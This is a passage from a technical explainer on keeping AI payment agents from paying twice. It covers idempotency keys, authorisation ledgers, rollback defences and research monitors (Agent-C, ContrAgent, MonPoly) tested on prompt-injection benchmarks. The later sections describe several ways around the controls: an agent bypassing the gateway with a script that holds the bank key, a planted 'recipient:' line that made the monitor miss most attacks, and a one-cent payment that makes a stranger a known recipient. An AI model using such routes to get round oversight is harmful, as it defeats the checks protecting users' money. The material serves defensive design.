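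A Prepared slot therefore isn't always safer than a nonce that the system spends before the call, as in Lan and colleagues' verifier for AP2. The table shows how much Bob receives if the system crashes at different moments:

| Design | Crash before the bank receives the request | Crash after the bank pays |
|---|---|---|
| Spend the nonce first and never resend | $0 | $500 |
| Keep a Prepared slot and resend to a bank that recognises the key | $500 | $500 |
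| Keep a Prepared slot and resend to a bank that ignores the key | $500 | $1,000 |
| Keep a Prepared slot and resend only if a reliable check finds no payment | $500 | $500 |

Spending the nonce first gives an at-most-once promise without any help from the bank. But a spent nonce looks the same whether or not the payment followed. If the agent concludes that the mandate failed and asks the user for a new one, Bob may still be paid twice. A Prepared slot is the better record, even when the bank ignores keys, because it records that the outcome is unknown. If the bank does ignore keys, the runtime must not resend the request automatically.

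### Services that offer no key

Email, older business systems and many physical devices cannot recognise a repeated request, so a developer has to choose a method that suits the action.

**The runtime can check whether an action took effect before retrying it.** It can search the bank's list of payments, look in an email account's sent folder or read a sensor on a machine. If it finds the effect, it doesn't need to retry. If it finds nothing, a retry is safe only if the records are up to date and the first request can no longer arrive. When a bank enforces an expiry time on each transfer request, the runtime can meet both conditions by waiting until the request has expired and allowing time for the records to update before it checks.

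The runtime also needs to recognise its own payment in the list. Stripe recommends that clients attach an identifier from their own records to each object they create, so that they can match the two later. An optional extension to the Model Context Protocol (MCP) lets a client check the status of a long-running task, using an identifier that the server returns first. If the reply containing that identifier is lost, the client can't search for the task, because MCP removed the method for listing tasks.

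**An agent can reserve first and confirm later.** Card payments work this way when a hotel places a hold on a guest's money and collects it later. Checkout.com has separate operations for authorising a payment, capturing the money and voiding the authorisation. If the reply to a hold request is lost, the runtime can place another hold and either void the first or let it lapse. No money has moved, although the user temporarily has less to spend.

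Confirmation can time out too, so this method helps only if the runtime confirms a specific hold by its number and the service collects each hold at most once. If there are two holds, the ledger must also prevent the agent from confirming both. Reserving works for bookings, stock and card payments, but not for bank transfers that have no separate hold step.

**A request to "set to X" is safer to repeat than a request to "add X".** An agent that controls a water tank could request "add 10 litres" or "fill to 50 litres". Repeating the first may flood the floor, while repeating the second does nothing once the tank holds 50 litres. Jena and Dalal note the same distinction in web requests, where PUT and DELETE are idempotent by definition but POST and PATCH are not. Oracle's *ONC+ Developer's Guide* describes a remote-call system with guaranteed at-least-once execution, in which procedures are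 expected to be idempotent so that extra calls cause no harm.

An agent can safely retry a request that sets a final state if it knows what state it wants and nobody else is changing it. Suppose an agent sets a thermostat to 20 degrees, the reply is lost, and the user then turns it down to 17. If the agent retries, it sets the thermostat back to 20. The device can prevent this by accepting a change only if the setting hasn't changed since the agent last read it. A payer can't set the recipient's bank balance to a chosen amount, but a request to "settle invoice 1041" can work in a similar way if the billing system refuses payment for an invoice that someone has already settled.

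A business may prefer to retry and then refund any duplicate payment, especially when a missed action would do serious harm and a refund is easy. This requires a reliable way to find duplicates and an effect that can be reversed. The double payment still breaks the budget rule, and the refund can also time out, so it needs protection against repetition too.

Some effects can't be undone. An agent can send a correction after a duplicate email, but it can't make the recipient forget the duplicate. *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (Algithami, 2026) points out that nobody can roll back a transaction on a public blockchain once it is final. If Bob received an extra $500 that way, the user could only ask him to send it back.

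**Stopping to ask a person** is the right choice when a duplicate would be harmful or irreversible and the runtime can't reliably check whether the action happened. It is a poor choice for an urgent action if nobody is available to answer. The person also needs a way to find out that the agent lacks, such as phoning the bank or looking at the machine, because otherwise they would be guessing too.

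## Enforcing invariants on a running agent, and the records this needs

When an agent asks to retry Bob's payment, a monitoring program has to find the approval, count its recorded uses, and then forward or refuse the call. Recent experiments suggest that this checking works well. The harder problems are calls that reach the bank without going through the monitor and records that are missing, wrong or forged.

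### Where the monitor sits

A monitor usually runs in a gateway, a program between the agent and its tools that receives every call and forwards only those the rules permit. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) places its monitor there because an agent's reasoning affects the outside world only through its calls. The gateway doesn't need access to that reasoning, so a company can keep the same rules when it changes models.

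The guarantee fails if the agent has another way to reach the bank. Suppose the gateway limits Bob's approval to one payment, but the agent can also run commands on a computer that holds the bank's access key. The agent could write a script that sends a second transfer. The gateway would receive only a call to run a script, which matches none of its payment rules, so it would record one payment while the bank recorded two. Xu and colleagues cite a principle from Saltzer and Schroeder (1975) that rules this out by requiring a system to check authorisation on every access to a protected object.

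The simplest way to close such paths is to give the bank's key only to the gateway. An agent that bypasses the gateway may still be able to contact the bank, but the bank will reject its requests.

Duplicate calls can also arise between the gateway and the bank. If the gateway's client library automatically retries after a timeout, the gateway may approve one call and the bank may receive two. The developer has to switch off these retries or give each one the same idempotency key as the original call.

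Agents that share an approval also need a shared record. If each agent has its own monitor and trace, each monitor could find no earlier payment and allow one.

### Agent-C checks calls as the model writes them

Kamath and colleagues built Agent-C, which checks a call before the model has finished its turn. A developer writes the rules with five basic forms:

- **Before:** whenever the agent makes one call, it must have made another call earlier.
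- **After:** whenever the agent makes one call, it must make another call later.
- **Seq:** the trace must contain one call followed by another.
- **Forall:** every call to a tool must meet a condition.
- **Exists:** at least one call to a tool must meet a condition.

The conditions can refer to a call's arguments, the results of earlier calls, and facts held by the tools, such as which customer owns an order. One rule for a shop requires refunds to go to the original payment method or a gift card.

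Agent-C translates each rule into a logical formula about positions in the trace. A Before rule for payments becomes the "earlier approval" formula, with a call to a confirmation tool in place of the approval. Agent-C then handles each call as follows:

1. The model writes the name of a tool and its arguments.
2. Agent-C checks that the arguments have the right types and reads any facts that the rules need from the tools.
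3. It adds the call to the trace and passes the trace and the rules to Z3, a solver. A solver is a program that looks for values that make a set of formulas true.
4. If Z3 finds a way to continue the trace that satisfies every rule, Agent-C allows the call.
5. Otherwise, Agent-C discards the call and has the model generate another. After a set number of failures, it gives the model an error message instead.

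Agent-C accepts a call only when Z3 confirms that a permitted continuation exists, so the agent can't make the call if Z3 times out (after two minutes in the experiments). Blocking the call is the safer way for a monitor to fail, because an attacker could otherwise disable the rules by overloading the monitor.

With an open-weight model, Agent-C can return to the start of a rejected call and make a different choice there. Commercial providers don't reveal the probabilities this requires, so with their models Agent-C has to request a whole new response. In tests with the small model Qwen3-8B, returning to the start of the call used up to 54% fewer output tokens and raised the share of retail tasks completed from 36.5% to 42.1%.

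Agent-C can't force a model to make a call that an After rule requires. If the model tries to finish before making the call, Agent-C ends the session with an error. Kamath and colleagues' proof that the agent follows the rules covers only sessions that end without this error.

### Agent-C's results

The tests used τ-bench, a benchmark in which agents serve simulated customers under a written company policy. It has 115 retail and 50 airline tasks. Kamath and colleagues added 17 of each in which the customer tries to get something the policy forbids, such as a refund for someone else's order.

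| | Claude Sonnet 4.5 alone | With Agent-C | GPT-5 alone | With Agent-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retail, policy followed | 93.0% | 100% | 91.9% | 100% |
| Retail, task also completed | 76.5% | 80.5% | 71.0% | 73.6% |
| Airline, policy followed | 70.0% | 100% | 71.3% | 100% |
| Airline, task also completed | 42.0% | 43.5% | 38.0% | 42.8% |
| Retail attacks, policy followed | 23.5% | 100% | 70.6% | 100% |
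| Airline attacks, policy followed | 47.1% | 100% | 78.4% | 100% |

Over all these tasks, the share in which the agent followed the policy rose from 77.4% to 100% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 83.7% to 100% for GPT-5. Kamath and colleagues report that utility, the share of ordinary tasks completed within the policy, rose from 71.8% to 75.2% for Claude and from 66.1% to 70.6% for GPT-5. Weighting the results in the table by the number of tasks gives lower averages but a similar improvement, from about 66% to 69% for Claude and from about 61% to 64% for GPT-5.

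The 100% figure follows largely from the design, because the test measures compliance with the policy that Agent-C enforces. The results for completed tasks are more informative, because a monitor that refuses calls could easily have made the agents less useful. These agents usually found a permitted way to continue. However, the monitor made ordinary tasks take 44% longer with the open-weight model Qwen3-32B.

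Both companies have since released newer models, which may break the policy less often on their own, but the guarantee doesn't depend on the model.

The guarantee depends on what an entry in the trace means. The shop's policy requires the customer's agreement before the agent cancels an order. Kamath and colleagues gave the agent a tool called *action_confirmed* to record this agreement, and the rule for cancellations requires an earlier call to it with the same order number. But the model makes that call itself, and the rule doesn't check it against what the customer said. If the model mistakenly makes the call when the customer hasn't agreed, it can then cancel the order without violating the rule. For Bob's $500, the confirmation screen, not the model, should add the entry.

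The rules can also be weaker than they look. Kamath and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write rules from the shop's policy and found that Qwen3-8B did as well with them as with hand-written rules on ordinary retail tasks. They print two rules for looking up a customer's details and describe both as correct. The hand-written rule requires the requested customer to be the one who logged in. The generated rule, as printed, accepts any customer number after a successful login, so one customer could apparently look up another's details. Ordinary tasks wouldn't reveal this mistake because honest customers ask about themselves.

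### Whether the rules can count uses

Agent-C's language has no operator for counting, so a Before rule alone would allow the double payment to Bob, as the "earlier approval" rule does.

A developer can forbid a second payment by negating a Seq rule. If the rule compares only the amount and the recipient, it also blocks Bob's second invoice. If each payment call names the authorisation it uses, the developer can write

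not Seq(pay(auth = a), true, pay(auth = b), a = b)

In words, no two payments may use the same authorisation. Together with a Before rule that requires that authorisation to be approved first, this gives the single-use rule for a budget of one. The runtime, not the model, has to fill in the authorisation's identifier. The ban on reuse also blocks a safe retry with the same idempotency key, so Bob is not paid if the first request never arrived.

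To enforce a budget of three uses, an Agent-C rule could read the number of uses so far from an authorisation ledger and check that it is below three. Kamath and colleagues assume that no other process changes the tools' data, so their guarantee doesn't cover two workers that both read "two used" and both pay. To prevent this, the ledger would still have to reserve each use atomically.

### Contracts with counters

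ContrAgent, Xiao and colleagues' system, can count directly. Its rules are contracts, each with an assumption about the agent's surroundings and a guarantee about the agent's behaviour. For Bob's payment, the assumption could be that the confirmation service supplies valid approvals, and the guarantee could be that the agent pays only after an approval and never more than $500. Because the two are separate, the report after a failure shows whether the agent broke its guarantee or the confirmation service supplied bad information.

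ContrAgent turns each contract into an automaton, a simple machine that moves between a fixed set of states as calls arrive. It keeps counters outside the automaton. When the agent proposes a call, ContrAgent checks whether a comparison such as "at most one transfer" would still hold and passes only the result, true or false, to the automaton. The work for each call doesn't grow with the length of the trace. If ContrAgent refuses a call, it removes the call from the trace and tells the model which contract was involved and, where possible, what to do instead.

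These counters have two weaknesses as protection against replay. They count calls to a tool rather than uses of an authorisation, so a limit of one transfer would block a second payment that the user had separately approved. They also belong to a session, so if an agent crashes and resumes in a new one, the count restarts from zero unless the developer carries it over. A ledger that records each authorisation avoids both problems, and a contract could use the ledger's count in place of the built-in one.

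Xiao and colleagues tested ContrAgent on SOPBench, which gives agents written procedures in seven areas, including banking and healthcare. The benchmark includes both permitted and forbidden tasks. The agent used Gemini 2.5 Flash, which is now several generations old.

| Method | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks blocked | Extra time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| No procedure given | 91% | 32% | None |
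| Procedure in the prompt | 64% | 94% | 0.9 seconds |
| Second model judges each call | 24% | 98% | 1.3 seconds |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% | 0.1 seconds |

The instructions in the prompt stopped most forbidden actions, but they led the agent to refuse permitted ones too. This got worse as the procedures became longer. With ten or more constraints, the prompted agent completed only 18% of permitted tasks, while ContrAgent kept the rate at 77% or above. With a weaker version of the model, prompting blocked only 45% of forbidden tasks, but ContrAgent still blocked 98%.

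### Running a monitor over recorded attacks

The results look much worse in the study by Kekatos and colleagues, who used the monitoring program MonPoly to find which agent runs broke any of their five "earlier approval" rules for risky actions. All the runs came from recordings that other researchers had published.

One main set of recordings came from STAC, a collection of attacks that build up harm through a series of innocent-looking calls. MonPoly flagged 347 of the 483 STAC attacks (71.8%). The other main set came from AgentDojo, where the attacks place instructions for the agent in an email or web page. Among runs with GPT-4o, MonPoly flagged 1,354 of 1,931 successful attacks (70.1%) and 36 of 123 harmless runs (29.3%).

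That many false alarms would make the rules unusable for blocking calls. At these rates, if one run in 1,000 contained a successful attack, the monitor would flag about 293 of the 999 harmless runs and miss the attack three times out of ten. Kekatos and colleagues recommend using these rules only to choose runs for a person to review.

The fault lies in the recordings, which lack facts that the rules depend on, and not in MonPoly. A version of MonPoly with a machine-checked proof of correctness and an independently written monitor both flagged the same 347 STAC attacks. None of the 6,899 GPT-4o runs from AgentDojo contains an approval, and only 6 of the STAC attacks do. Without approvals, "no payment without an earlier approval" flags every payment. In AgentDojo's banking tasks, the rules caught 97.4% of successful attacks but flagged 79.2% of harmless runs, because the agent's normal work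 there is to make payments. The recordings also have no timestamps, so nobody can use them to test a rule that an approval expires after 24 hours.

The approvals are missing from AgentDojo's recordings because the user sends one message at the start and never gets a chance to answer a proposal. In τ-bench, the customer and the agent converse, and Kekatos and colleagues found that customers had given permission before a change in 1,039 of 1,980 recorded runs.

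MonPoly also depends on a program that maps tool names to events. An early version treated any name containing "ack", short for acknowledge, as an approval. This matched "Slack", the workplace chat service, so 595 calls that added or removed Slack users counted as approvals and suppressed later warnings. Correcting this and similar errors raised detection in AgentDojo from 61.6% to 70.1%.

### Why one monitor scores 100% and another 70%

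Agent-C's 100% measures how often an agent followed a written policy, while MonPoly's 70.1% is the share of successful attacks that broke one of five general rules. Neither figure directly measures harm, because an agent can cause harm without breaking a rule, and some violations may be harmless.

The double payment to Bob satisfies a Before rule even though it is harmful. Harmless violations are also common. Xiao and colleagues replayed customer-service runs in which Claude 3.7 had reached the right result. In 97–99% of them, the agent had at some point broken the company's policy, without losing anyone money, by writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same turn.

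The monitors also had different information. Agent-C could look up who owned an order and used rules written for that shop, while MonPoly had only old recordings and rules meant to fit any agent.

Xiao and colleagues also replayed AgentDojo's recordings, and ContrAgent cut the success rate of the main attack on GPT-4o from 47.7% to 11.1%. It blocked only one of the harmless tasks that the agent would otherwise have completed. However, its rules took the permitted recipients for each task partly from the benchmark's own list of correct actions. A real company has no such list for future requests, so its false alarm rate would probably fall between those of the two studies.

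Rules about tool calls can't stop an attack that involves no forbidden call. Across 22 models, 82% of the attacks that ContrAgent missed made no malicious tool call. Some only distracted the agent from its task, and others affected only its written reply.

A replay also can't show how an agent would respond to a refusal. The agent might find a permitted route, as Agent-C's agents often did, or try a different way to cause the same harm.

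### A record that rules can use

Kekatos and colleagues propose that agent software record twelve fields for each event. The table applies them to Bob's payment.

| Field | Example | What it helps to check |
|---|---|---|
| timestamp | 14:02:10 on 7 October | Whether the approval has expired |
| actor | The payment agent | Who made the call |
| tool | Bank transfer | Which rules apply |
| action | Pay | Which rules apply |
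| object | Invoice 1041 | Whether the user approved this item |
| recipient | Bob's account number | Whether the money goes to the right person |
| source | The user's address book | Where the account number came from |
| approval_id | The user's click on "approve" | Which approval the payment uses |
| session_id | The agent's current session | Whether a contact or approval is older than the session |
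| state_before | Invoice unpaid | Whether the action is still needed |
| state_after | Invoice paid | Whether the action took effect |
| trust_domain | The user's own records | Whether a stranger could have written the information |

Most of this is easy to record, because the software already has it when the agent calls a tool. The approval_id matters most for replay protection, because it is needed to count the actions taken under each authorisation.

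The list has no separate fields for the amount, the budget or the idempotency key. A payment system would need to add them or store them with the approval. It would also need to allow state_after to be "unknown" for payments that time out.

### When an attacker writes the record

A rule that uses more of the trace can separate attacks from ordinary work more accurately. Kekatos and colleagues replaced their general payment rule with one that flags a transfer only if the recipient has never appeared in the user's account records. On AgentDojo's banking tasks, this reduced false alarms from 44% to 24% of harmless runs, while detection fell from 79% to 70%.

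However, the program that checked this rule searched earlier messages for text such as "recipient:" followed by an account number, without checking where the text came from. An attacker could therefore make an account look familiar by writing one line in that format.

The researchers added such a line to runs that the monitor had flagged. The monitor stopped flagging 94% of 403 attacks that sent money and 99% of 203 attacks that sent email to an outsider. Mentioning the account in an ordinary sentence had no effect, because the program didn't recognise it as a record. The planted line works on the monitor, so the attack doesn't need to deceive the language model.

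To repair the rule, they made the monitor accept a recipient as known only if it appeared in the response to a lookup the agent had actually made. Every planted line then failed, and the rates of detection and false alarms did not change. The weak and repaired rules gave identical results on recordings without a planted line, so a company that tested its monitor only on such recordings could not tell them apart.

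The repair doesn't help if an attacker can forge a lookup or control the service that answers it. A list of past payments is a better source for the lookup than an inbox, because anyone can send the user a message. Even that list isn't fully safe. The rule treats people who have sent the user money as known, so Eve could become a known recipient by sending the user one cent.

Kekatos and colleagues suggest three further conditions that could not be tested because the recordings were too sparse. A trusted contact should be older than the current session, an approval should name the exact recipient and amount, and a payment to someone new should need explicit confirmation. The last two would stop Eve's one-cent trick if the system counted her as new until the user had approved a payment to her.

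### When a trusted description is wrong

Some records are wrong even though no one has attacked them. CapLease, the authorisation ledger from Xu and colleagues, protects only actions that the organisation has marked as high-risk. It identifies these actions from descriptions of each tool, and signing a description doesn't correct a mistake already in it.

Suppose an employee labels the bank transfer tool as read-only, meaning it only looks things up. A runtime that relies on the label won't request an authorisation, and the ledger won't create a record. The agent could then pay Bob any number of times without a payment appearing in the ledger. Xu and colleagues' guarantee doesn't cover this case, and they evaluate wrong inputs separately from attacks.

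A company can catch many such mistakes by calling each supposedly read-only tool on a test account and checking whether anything changed. It can also treat any tool without a reviewed label as high-risk, which leads to some unnecessary approvals but prevents unknown tools from skipping the ledger.

### When the ledger returns to an earlier state

A ledger that was correct when written can become wrong if an older copy replaces it. An administrator might load last night's backup after a disk failure, or a database might switch to a copy that is a few seconds behind. This happened when restoring a Vault snapshot revived a single-use token.

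The effect on Bob's payment depends on when the backup was made. In the table, the bank has already paid Bob once and recognises repeated idempotency keys, and the agent asks to pay him again after the restore.

| Time of the backup | What the restored ledger shows | What Bob receives in total |
|---|---|---|
| Before the approval | No record; a new one may get a new key | $1,000 if the key is new |
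| After the approval, before the call | One unused slot, with the original key | $500, or $1,000 if the bank has deleted the key |
| After the slot became Prepared, before the receipt | An unknown outcome, with the original key | $500, or $1,000 if the bank has deleted the key |
| After the receipt | A used slot | $500 |

In the middle two cases, CapLease can recompute the original key because the backup holds all the inputs. A ledger that generated a random key for each attempt would lose this protection.

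Signing the ledger doesn't prevent the problem, because an old copy still has a valid signature, just like Eve's copy of Ann's payment request. Adding a hash of the previous entry to each entry doesn't prevent it either. Changing an old entry would break the chain of hashes, but an old copy only lacks the latest entries, so its chain is still valid.

The system therefore needs some evidence of the ledger's age that the restore doesn't change. One method is a counter that can only go up, stored outside the ledger and its backups:

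1. Each time the ledger changes, the system writes the next number into it and raises the outside counter to match.
2. When the ledger starts, it compares its own number with the counter.
3. If its number is lower, the ledger is an old copy and must not approve any payments.

A crash between the two updates in step 1 complicates this. If the counter goes up first, the newest ledger looks old and the system refuses to start. If the ledger changes first, it may be one number ahead of the counter, and the system needs a safe rule for accepting it.

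Researchers have developed defenses against rollback for programs that run in protected hardware. *Memoir* (Parno and colleagues, 2011) describes a system that keeps a short summary of all past requests in a security chip, so that after a crash the program can finish the interrupted request but can't replace it with a different one. Hardware counters are slow, and their memory wears out after many updates. *ROTE* (Matetic and colleagues, 2017) describes a system that keeps the counters on a group of other machines instead, so an attacker has to roll back or control enough of those machines at once.

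Neither system was built for AI agents, but an authorisation ledger has the same need. A small company could keep the counter with a separate provider, as long as nobody restores the counter and the ledger from the same backup. When comparing the two shows that the ledger is out of date, the company still has to work out which approvals have already been used. It can do this by matching the bank's list of payments to the approvals, if each payment carries an identifier that the bank stores.
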